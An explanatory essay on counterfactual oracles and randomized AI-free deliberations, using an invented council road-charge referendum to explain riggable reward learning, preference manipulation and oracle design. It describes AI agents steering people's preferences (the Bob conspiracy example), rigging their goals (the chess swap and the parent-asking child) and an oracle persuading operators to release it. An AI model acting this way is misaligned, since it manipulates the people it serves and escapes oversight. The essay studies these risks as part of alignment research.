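# Counterfactual oracles and randomized AI-free deliberations: learning what a group wants without AI influence

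## An AI that can change the decision it is meant to follow

Counterfactual oracles and randomized AI-free deliberations are two methods for finding out what a group of people would decide if an artificial intelligence (AI) had not influenced them. In both, the people running the system withhold the AI's output from the group on randomly chosen occasions and record what happens. They then use those records as evidence about the occasions when the group did receive the output. The methods come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and they address the problem that an AI can change what people want.

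In an invented example, a city council asks citizens' assemblies to decide whether to charge people for driving into the centre. The assemblies are groups of residents who read briefing material, discuss it and vote. An AI drafts the briefings, answers members' questions and forecasts the result. The council has also told the AI to follow the assemblies' decision when it later draws up the details of the scheme. With the AI's material, 62% of members support the charge. The council sees this result but doesn't know that support would have been 54% without the material.

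An eight-point difference could change the decision even though both figures are majorities. If the city's rules required 60% for a new charge, the AI's briefings would have determined the decision that the AI then carried out as the will of the residents.

The missing 54% is the residents' *uninfluenced will*, meaning what a group would decide if a specified AI's output had not reached it. "Uninfluenced" here means only free of the AI's influence. Newspapers, neighbours and the motorists' lobby have all still influenced the 54%.

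### Why "do what the group decides" is unstable

The instruction would be sound if the group's decision did not depend on the AI. But once the AI writes the group's briefings, it can change the decision it is meant to follow.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a small model. At each step, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would currently rate the exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI's reward at each step is the score Bob would give at that moment, exposing him every time loses it 100 once and gains it 100 on each later step. Over any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is therefore to convert him, even though it was only given the aim of pleasing him.

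Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts as a believer, it leads the AI to feed him conspiracy theories permanently. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count. Each either rewarded influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing.

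The assemblies are in a position like Bob's. An AI that earns credit for carrying out the residents' decision smoothly does better when the decision is popular and easy to carry out, and it can use its briefings to make both more likely. Theorists would call a vote based on those briefings *riggable*, meaning that the AI can shift the expected conclusion of the learning process by its own actions. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* when its conclusion depends only on facts that the AI's actions don't affect.

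An AI can also influence the decision without having an incentive to. Whoever drafts a briefing has to put either the cleaner air or the cost to commuters first, and the order affects readers. Voters already get information, advice and election forecasts from the same general-purpose chatbots. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five popular chatbots before the American midterm elections whom to vote for in races in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates who matched the user's stated politics. Researchers whom NPR interviewed had tested seven chatbot services and found that all of them commonly cited betting markets when a user asked who was winning.

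### Forecasts that make themselves true

That last service causes a kind of problem that is much older than AI. Suppose a newspaper predicts that a healthy bank will fail within the week. Depositors read the story and withdraw their money. The bank holds only a small part of its deposits as cash, so it runs out and fails. The prediction was *self-fulfilling*, meaning that it came true because people heard it. Now suppose the central bank reads the same story and lends the bank enough cash to cover every withdrawal. The bank survives, and the prediction was *self-defeating*, meaning that it turned out false because people heard it. Neither outcome shows how the bank would have fared without the story.

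A forecast can also move a vote toward or away from the result it predicts. In an example from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win keeps that candidate's supporters at home, making the result closer than it would have been.

A clever enough forecaster could, in principle, allow for the effect of its own forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recalls that economists proved this in 1954, against earlier claims that nobody can predict social events. If *f*(*p*) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *p*, then a public forecast is correct when *f*(*p*) = *p*. Under mild conditions at least one such *p* exists, but there may be several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, while her investors read the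 answer too. If the AI announces 10%, investors stay away and the chance of success becomes 10%, whereas if it announces 90%, they invest and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the AI announces, and this also determines the company's prospects.

Even when only one forecast would come true, it can be the wrong number for the council's purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated companies whose profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. The forecast that would come true is 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. A system that learned only from its published forecasts, and adjusted until its errors vanished, would settle on 10.5 and be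 exactly right every time, but its records would not show that the company would have earned 6 without a forecast.

Real elections show that such effects can be large even without AI. In April 2026, ballot materials failed to reach thirteen voting centres in Lima, and about 55,000 registered electors had to vote a day late, after pollsters had published their election-night estimates. In *Information and voting*, Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026) compared those centres with similar ones that had voted on time. Jorge Nieto, a presidential candidate whom the estimates placed within reach of the runoff, did better at the late centres by 11.2% of the registered electorate, while several candidates with less chance of reaching it lost ground. However, the late voters differed from the others in more than what they had read. Their abstention rate was 5.8 points higher, and nobody can say for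 certain which voters stayed away. Gallardo and colleagues matched the centres on past votes, demographics and income, but matching accounts only for measured differences.

### What a randomized control group shows

Drawing lots removes that doubt, and this is the whole reason for bringing chance into the matter.

Each assembly in the city has two possible results. *Y*₁ is the share of its members who would support the charge with the AI's material, and *Y*₀ is the share who would support it without that material. The AI's effect on the assembly is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. The council can never observe both results for one assembly, because members who have read a briefing cannot go back to not having read it.

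If every assembly uses the AI, the council learns only the average of *Y*₁, which is 62%. The AI could have raised support from 54%, left it unchanged, or lowered it from 70%. Convening another hundred assemblies with the AI would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these happened.

Suppose instead that the council draws lots to decide which assemblies work without the AI. These *AI-free assemblies* form the control group, and the rest are *assisted assemblies*. An assembly full of commuters is then as likely as any other to be AI-free, and the same holds for every other trait, including traits nobody thought to record. Apart from chance differences, which shrink as the number of assemblies grows, the two groups differ only in whether they used the AI. The average among the AI-free assemblies therefore estimates *Y*₀ for the whole city, and the difference between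 the two groups' averages estimates the AI's effect. Letting assemblies volunteer to work without the AI would make these estimates unreliable, because the volunteers might well be the ones who distrust both the AI and the road charge.

Polling members before and after they read the briefings is no substitute for a deliberation without the AI. People in assemblies also change their minds for good reasons that have nothing to do with the AI, and comparing the two polls would wrongly count those changes as the AI's influence.

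### How large the effect is

Several teams have now measured how AI affects political opinion, most of them using control groups of this kind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the condition closest to a briefing, participants read a 200-word message written by an AI. The message moved average opinion by 6.1 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when the later GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the leading models of the time moved opinion more, by roughly 9 to 12 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

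The researchers had told those models to persuade, which a city council presumably would not do. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the council's situation. In it, 616 people in Britain rated, from 0 to 10, whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some of them then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group recorded their own views with no AI present, to separate the AI's effect from the effect of thinking about the subject. With no instruction to take a side, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which is a little under 4 points on a 100-point scale. When told to maintain that feminism has gone too far, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. The experiment covered one topic and one model, since retired, so I would not rely on the exact number, and a different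 model might move people in another direction or hardly at all. But the result does show that an AI can shift opinion without being told to persuade.

Written summaries have a similar effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions, with or without an AI summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies moved reliably only when the summary stressed harms.

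None of these figures converts directly into votes. If average agreement rises by 6 points out of 100, the share of people who vote yes may rise by more or less than that, depending on how many were close to switching to yes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on actions, with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. However, the participants were paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes little effort. The versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a city that wants to know how the AI affects votes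 should count votes in its control group rather than rely on an opinion survey.

Printing "written by AI" on the council's briefings would be a simpler remedy, but it might not make readers discount them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written policy message. Their views moved 9.74 points on average from before reading to after, though there was no comparison group that read no message. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved.

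### Withholding the AI at random

The remaining option is to withhold the AI or its answers at random, which can be done in two ways. The first is a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed. Its operators hide its answer from everyone on random occasions and reward it only for accuracy on those occasions, so its best answer is a forecast of what happens when nobody reads the answer. The second is to keep randomly chosen assemblies free of the AI and use their votes as evidence of what the group wants without AI influence.

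Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because whoever asks is about to read it, so the answer describes a situation that won't occur. This objection seems right if the goal is to forecast the vote, since 54% is a poor forecast of a result that will be 62%. But the council wants to know how much of the 62% is due to the residents and how much to the briefings, and it needs both figures to compare them. It may even decide that the 62% deserves more weight, if the briefings taught people true things they would otherwise have missed.

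To get the figure without AI influence, the city first has to define "without the AI", which is harder than it sounds. It then has to build the oracle or set up the AI-free assemblies, and work out how many times it must go without the AI's help to learn anything from them. Meanwhile, it has to keep the AI's influence out of the control groups, whose members own phones and have friends in the other assemblies. Someone also has to protect the random draw from anyone who would gain by rigging it, including the AI. Even then, a trained system may not respond to its rewards in the way the design assumes. Once the council has both figures, 54% and 62%, it will still need to decide what to do about the road charge.

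## Deciding what "without the AI" means

The council's 54% is the support the road charge would have had without the AI's material, but there are several ways to go without it. City staff could write the briefings instead, or there could be no briefings. The assembly could meet with no AI in the room, even though half its members had asked a chatbot about road charging the week before. Each arrangement could produce a different percentage, so the council has to choose an arrangement before it measures anything. It also has to check that the AI can't influence the percentage under that arrangement.

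*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out such a check. It considers an agent, a program that chooses actions, which has to learn its goal while already pursuing it. The goal is a *reward function*, a rule that scores everything the agent does and sees. The agent's *learning process* uses its complete history of actions and observations to assign a probability to each possible reward function. "Carry out whatever the assemblies decide" is a learning process in this sense, because the history contains the AI's briefings and the votes that followed, and the votes settle which road scheme the AI works for.

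### A child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either parent and will adopt the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points to the child, while medicine is worth 1. Whether this rule lets the child steer its own career depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the parents' answers before it asks.

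If the child is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. A child that maximises its points will ask its mother. The process is riggable, and the child isn't learning anything.

Now suppose the parents have already agreed on an answer, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the career will be the same. The child only learns something that was already true, so the process is uninfluenceable.

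The case is less obvious when the child gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of answers. Whichever parent it asks, it has a one-half chance of hearing "banker". It can't raise that chance, so the process is *unriggable*. But the parents disagree in two of the four combinations, and there the child's choice of parent still decides its career. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that this process is not uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certain and asking the father makes medicine certain. If the right career were a fact about that world, it would therefore have to be both banking and medicine.

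The general definitions follow the same pattern. Let P(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function *R* after the complete history *h*, and let a *policy* π be a plan for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(*h* | π) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*, summed over all *h* and *R*,

is the same for every policy. This has to hold from every point partway through the process as well as from the start. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed table Q(*R* | *μ*), which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment *μ*, satisfies

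P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*μ* | *h*) × Q(*R* | *μ*), summed over all *μ*.

Under this second condition, the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the example of the child with four equally likely combinations shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

A chess example from the same paper shows that this gap can matter a great deal. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two goals but not the colours. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. After a swap, however, the agent's goal in every game is for its opponent to win, the reverse of what was intended. The agent chooses to swap because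 losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Processes of this kind are also fragile. In a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong points out that the child's process is unriggable only because the two kinds of disagreement are exactly equally likely. If the child reads one parent's diary before asking, the two kinds will probably no longer be equally likely, and the child can then steer the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents have agreed beforehand, reading a diary doesn't create this problem, because it changes what the child expects to hear from both parents equally.

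An AI that can choose which districts' assemblies to consult is in the child's position. Its choice can't shift the expected result while it knows nothing about the districts, but once it has read the last election's returns, it can shift the result by picking districts full of commuters or cyclists.

An agent with a riggable process will even give up reward to steer it. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. A child who knows both answers still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is the worse action by both the banker's scoring and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the rewards makes the agent's best policy certain to do worse than an alternative by every reward function it might learn.

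### Averaging over a default policy

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can set its own goal by writing the reward itself. They can instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

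To turn this into a formula, the designers choose a default policy π₀, such as staying switched off. They then define

Q(*R* | *μ*) = Σ P(*h* | π₀, *μ*) × P(*R* | *h*), summed over all *h*.

For each environment, this means listing the histories that the default policy could produce there, applying the original learning process to each one, and averaging the results, weighting each by the probability of its history. The agent's actual actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so it only has to learn which environment it is in. If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, the right career is whatever she would say, and asking the father can't change it.

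An agent that uses this formula has to calculate what would happen under the default policy from its own model of the world. Randomly withholding the AI lets people observe the outcome instead. In every AI-free assembly, the AI actually follows the default policy of staying out, so the assembly's vote is one draw from the distribution in the formula.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a *gridworld*, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one square south. Each move costs 0.1. Until the agent has asked a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The researchers trained a standard agent, which learned its goal by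 asking, and a counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to walk straight to the mother. They ran the training 1,000 times for each setup.

In the most telling case, both parents would say "doctor" and the agents know it. Asking either parent would leave the standard agent with the doctor's low rewards, so it asks neither and goes north to the money, which the mixed reward function values at half of 10. It expects a score of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have named, the money is worth nothing and the agent's actual score is −0.1. The counterfactual agent takes medicine as its goal from the start, because the mother would have named it, and fetches the stethoscope for a score of 0.9.

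When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walks to the mother and back for an answer it could already predict. It scores 9.5, while the counterfactual agent scores 9.9. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects to score 5.2, but its true score is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

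"Truly" here depends on the researchers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct, and asking the mother was also the counterfactual agent's default policy. Had they treated the father's answer as correct, the counterfactual agent would have been the one making mistakes in the worlds where the parents disagree. The result with two "doctor" answers is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which parent is right. The city example closely parallels it, since an AI that expects the assemblies to reject a road charge it could easily carry out does better if they never meet.

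The formula protects only the content of the goal. An agent can still gain by learning sooner what the mother would have said, and the formula doesn't restrict how it finds out. Armstrong and colleagues add that people have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If people can still modify the learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable.

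### Judging by the preferences people would have had

A default policy can also serve as a standard for judging what an AI does to people. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way. They compare how a person's preferences develop under the AI with their *natural reward evolution*, meaning how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. One of the eight objectives in their comparison, natural shifts, scores the AI by those undisturbed preferences. The AI maximises

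E[ Σ P(*θ*ₜ = *θ* | π₀) × *R*(*θ*; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ],

where the sum runs over every time step *t* from 0 to *H* − 1 and every state of mind *θ* the person could be in. P(*θ*ₜ = *θ* | π₀) is the chance that the person would be in that state of mind at step *t* if the AI had followed the inactive policy π₀. *R* is the score that a person in that state of mind would give to the AI's action *a*ₜ and to the change it makes in the situation, from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁.

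Bob, the man an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, stays sceptical if he starts as a sceptic and the AI leaves him alone. Every exposure to conspiracy theories therefore counts as −100, and the AI never exposes him. In the same model, if he starts as a believer and the AI does nothing, he returns to scepticism, so after the first step the AI has to satisfy the sceptic he would have become. An AI that went by his initial preferences would keep him a believer permanently.

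If the council tells its AI to serve the opinions residents would have had without the AI, it is adopting a version of natural shifts. AI-free assemblies are a way to estimate the probabilities in the formula. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend from one person to the combined preferences of a group, in which case their objections to natural shifts would also apply to the council's plan.

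One objection to natural shifts is that it rules out using AI to improve people's preferences. If the briefings correct a false belief about how much the road charge would cost commuters, the AI still has to follow the opinion based on that belief.

They also show that the objective can still reward influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. Without encouragement he never tries, so his natural preferences continue to favour poetry. An AI that serves those preferences pushes him into a poet's life, which he hates. The AI has changed what he wants by satisfying the preferences he would have had without it. Similarly, giving the council's AI a target free of AI influence doesn't stop it from influencing residents as it pursues that target. If 54% of residents would want the charge without the AI's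 help, the AI could still pursue the charge by wearing down the other 46%.

The table shows the best policy for Bob, who starts as a sceptic, and for Derek under each of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues compared.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
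| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter their natural evolution | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no planning ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
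| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them: no state of mind may rate the result below inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The constrained objective and ParetoUD, short for "Pareto unambiguous desirability", treat both men well, but only by having the AI do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes ParetoUD's test, so ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. That slightly overstates the problem, because ParetoUD also rejects any policy that another acceptable policy improves on. Carroll and colleagues describe a person stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, whose possible future selves all agree that staying stuck is worst. In that case, ParetoUD requires the AI to help. But a proposal such as a road charge, which some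 residents would resent however their views developed, is unlikely to produce such agreement.

A better formula wouldn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Yet the two examples have the same mathematical structure, down to the scores, so any rule that uses only the structure must treat them alike. The council can't tell from 54% and 62% whether its briefings affected residents the way the conspiracy theories affected Bob or the way exercise affected Diana, so it would have to look at what the briefings contained.

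### Which kinds of absence a draw can create

All these formulas need a default policy, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. Even for a toy model of clickbait, they called their definition of "doing nothing", which was showing ordinary news, somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content also disagree about the baseline. They have compared the algorithms' feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, other recommendation systems, random recommendations and having no platform at all.

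For a group decision, the main choice is how much of the AI's contribution to remove. The council could remove a single answer. If its AI publishes a forecast of the vote, a random erasure event could hide the forecast from everyone while the AI kept writing the briefings. Or the council could remove everything the AI contributes to a deliberation, drawing lots to decide which assemblies work without it. Both kinds of removal can be randomized, but their results may differ. Support might be 61% without the forecast and 54% without any of the AI's material. The council could use the 61% to judge the forecast's influence, but not the influence of the briefings. There is a separate dispute about whether a situation in which nobody reads the answer is the right one to ask about.

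The council also has to decide what replaces the AI. Kanwal and Tran separate an AI's actions from the *interaction structure* that designers and institutions control, meaning how a system presents information, frames options and asks for input. If the AI-free assemblies lose their briefings along with the AI, the comparison mixes the AI's effect with the effect of having a briefing. Staff-written briefings in the same format would avoid this, but any slant in them would then influence the 54%.

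Even the wording of the question matters. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people formed their preferences partly in response to how they were asked. In one classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the numbers were equivalent. An AI-free assembly therefore produces a decision under particular conditions rather than uncovering a will that its members already had. Comparing it with assisted assemblies is fair only if they meet under the same conditions apart from the AI.

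A random draw can keep AI out of a meeting, but it can't place a city in a society without AI. The members of the meeting will have read newspapers and heard politicians that rely on AI, and they arrive with opinions they formed earlier. An experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite had a similar limit. Before the 2018 American elections, researchers had randomly chosen people deactivate their Facebook accounts, and those people followed the news less and became less polarised. The experiment measured the effect of leaving Facebook while almost everyone else stayed on it. It couldn't show what people would have thought in an America without Facebook, where the campaigns and the news would have been different.

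A similar limit applies over time. Suppose the AI helps this year's assemblies, they adopt the charge, and the council draws lots again next year. Next year's AI-free assemblies will consist of people who have paid the charge for months and read the AI's explanations of it. Their votes will show what residents decide if the AI stays out from next year on, not what they would have decided if the council had never used it. In the terms of the envelope example, the default policy now begins next year instead of when people first turned the AI on. The AI can therefore affect next year's record by what it does this year, so the process as a whole is no longer uninfluenceable, even though each draw is fair.

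### This vote, this issue or many issues

Once the council has settled on a default, it must still decide which result it wants to know. It might want to know how one particular assisted assembly would have voted without the AI, the average vote on the road charge without the AI across all the assemblies that could consider it, or the average vote without the AI across all the questions it puts to assemblies.

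As before, *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are an assembly's support with and without the AI's material. Drawing lots reveals the average *Y*₀ because the draw doesn't depend on how an assembly would vote. If *Z* = 0 marks the AI-free assemblies, then

E[*Y*₀ | *Z* = 0] = E[*Y*₀],

where E stands for the average. No such equation exists for a single assisted assembly, whose *Y*₀ the council never sees.

Two invented cities show how much this can leave open. In both, half of the AI-free assemblies give the charge 44% support and half give it 64%, while half of the assisted assemblies give it 52% and half give it 72%. The averages are 54% and 62%, as in the council's example. In the first city, the AI's briefings add 8 points everywhere, turning 44% into 52% and 64% into 72%. In the second, they turn 44% into 72% and 64% into 52%. The experiment's results would look the same in both cities, however many assemblies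 took part. But an assisted assembly that voted 72% in favour would have voted 64% without the AI in the first city and 44% in the second, so the AI reversed that assembly's majority only in the second city.

Recording more about each assembly helps somewhat. If AI-free assemblies from commuter districts always vote close to 44%, an assisted assembly from such a district would probably have done the same without the AI. The estimate is still an average, though over a smaller and more similar group. It is a good guide to a single assembly only if assemblies in that group would hardly differ without the AI, which depends on the residents and can't be guaranteed by the draw.

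An average over many issues can hide even more of the AI's influence. If the AI adds 8 points to support for road charges and takes 8 points from support for bus lanes, its average effect is zero. An AI could even reverse every decision the city makes. If half of the city's proposals would have passed without it, half would still pass with it, just as the chess agent's average goal stayed the same when it swapped. A council that wants to know what residents think about the road charge therefore needs AI-free assemblies on that issue. The average over many issues is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether the AI tends to push residents towards approving whatever the council proposes.

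For some decisions, though, the council cannot form an average on the issue itself. A citywide referendum happens once, and if every voter sees the same published forecast, no comparable group votes without it. The council can withhold the AI's forecasts only on other questions, so it needs a model that can learn from those questions how votes turn out when nobody sees a forecast, and apply that to the referendum.

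## Withholding the answer at random: the counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle is a design for such a model. In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed theirs to guard against a more serious danger than a skewed vote. They assume that the oracle may be far more intelligent than its users, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade them to release it from confinement. If release brings the oracle more reward than an honest answer does, it will give the persuasive answer. The operators could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads the answer. But then the oracle would never receive any reward for its answers, so it would have no incentive to make them accurate.

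Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle for accuracy only on occasions when nobody reads the answer. Suppose the council has called a referendum on the road charge. City staff write all the leaflets, and the AI contributes only a forecast of the yes vote, which the council means to publish a month before polling day. The forecast then goes through five steps:

1. The council asks what percentage of voters will support the charge and names the source that will settle the question, the official count.
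2. The oracle answers, and a sealed system records the answer before anyone sees it.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is the *withholding probability*, ε, which might be 1 in 20.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then publish the forecast. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the zero.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. The city votes without a forecast, and after the count an automatic scorer compares the recorded answer with the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

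A vote held after an erasure is a *reference occasion*, one on which the council withholds the AI's output and records what people decide.

The oracle has to answer before it has access to the result of the draw. Published answers all earn zero reward, so if the oracle had access to a result that meant publication, it would have no incentive to give a careful forecast rather than a random number. For the same reason, the council can't exempt its most important votes from the draw. If it promised to always publish the referendum forecast, the oracle would earn nothing for getting the referendum right, even if it had earned a great deal on votes about libraries and bus lanes.

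### Why the best answer is the vote without a forecast

Let *F* be the result of the vote, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the erasure event. *I*_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true expectation.

Some sensible-looking rewards fail this test. Suppose the oracle thinks that results of 50%, 52% and 60% are equally likely, so that its expectation is 54%. If the scorer deducts the size of the error, the oracle does best by answering 52%, which costs it 3.3 points on average, while 54% costs it 4. If the scorer deducts the square of the error, the best answer is 54%, because

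E[(*F* − *o*)²] = Var(*F*) + (E[*F*] − *o*)².

The variance, Var(*F*), measures how uncertain the result is, and the answer doesn't affect it. The other term vanishes when *o* = E[*F*].

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules. Take any smooth function *g* whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and set

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*).

This is the height, at the point *F*, of the straight line that touches the graph at *o*. Its average over the oracle's uncertainty is the line's height at E[*F*]. A line that touches an upward-curving graph lies below it everywhere else, so the oracle does best by choosing *o* = E[*F*]. Setting *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term *F*² that an erased answer can't affect.

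The expected reward for an answer *o* is therefore

E[*R* | *o*] = P(*E* | *o*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*, *o*] + P(not *E* | *o*) × 0.

Simplifying this takes several assumptions:

- **The draw ignores the answer.** P(*E* | *o*) is then a constant, ε, which must be above zero.
- **Nobody learns an erased answer.** The vote after an erasure then has the same distribution whatever the oracle wrote.
- **The scorer records the true result.** The oracle can't gain by corrupting the record.
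- **The oracle seeks only this round's reward.** If it also gained from later rounds, or from anything else in the world, a published answer could still be worth something to it.

Under these assumptions,

E[*R* | *o*] = ε × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*],

and because *S* is proper, the best answer is *o* = E[*F* | *E*], the expected vote given that nobody reads the forecast. The withholding probability only scales the reward. Making erasures rarer lowers what the oracle can expect to earn, but doesn't change which answer earns the most.

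To use the answer, the council must also assume that votes with erased forecasts are otherwise like the rest. If officials erased forecasts only for minor local matters, E[*F* | *E*] would describe only votes on such matters. Choosing at random which forecasts to erase prevents this. The oracle may still have an interest in the draw's outcome, since a round with a reward of zero may be better or worse for it than a scored one.

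### What the oracle would forecast for the road charge

Suppose that 54% would vote for the charge with no forecast, and that some voters like to join the winning side. If the council announces a forecast *p*, support becomes

0.54 + 0.6 × (*p* − 0.5).

A forecast of 50% leaves the vote at 54%, and each point above that adds 0.6 of a point.

A forecaster that learns from published forecasts might announce 54% and get a result of 56.4%. At the next similar votes, it would announce 56.4% and get 57.8%, then announce 57.8% and get 58.7%. Its errors would shrink to zero as its forecasts approached 60%, the only forecast that matches the result it leads to when published.

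The counterfactual oracle predicts 54% support. When the random draw allows the council to publish that answer, support rises to 56.4%, so the public sees a forecast that missed by 2.4 points. The miss is useful because it is the effect of publishing the forecast. In a real referendum, the miss would also include ordinary forecasting error, and the council would have to average over many referendums to separate the two.

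Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead. The method applies when the outcome rises smoothly with the forecast and announcing a range never produces a result outside those that the individual forecasts in it would produce. The range then runs from the result without a forecast to the self-fulfilling result that repeated asking would reach, here from 54% to 60%. A reader may settle on any number in the range, or on a narrower range, and the vote will still fall inside the published one, so the range stays true after publication, unlike a forecast of 54%. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to reports the oracle never made, since only the report it makes can be compared with a real outcome. Random erasure supplies one of these missing reactions, the reaction to no report, which gives the lower end of the range.

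Rewarding published forecasts can also produce worse errors than a drift from 54% to 60%. Suppose the council asks for the *chance* that the charge will pass, and announcing a chance *p* makes the true chance 0.54 + 0.6 × (*p* − 0.5). Announcing 60% is again accurate, because it makes the true chance 60%. Under the squared-error rule, the average penalty for that forecast is 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 84% and lowers the average penalty to 0.16. The forecaster scores better by exaggerating because doing so makes the result more certain.

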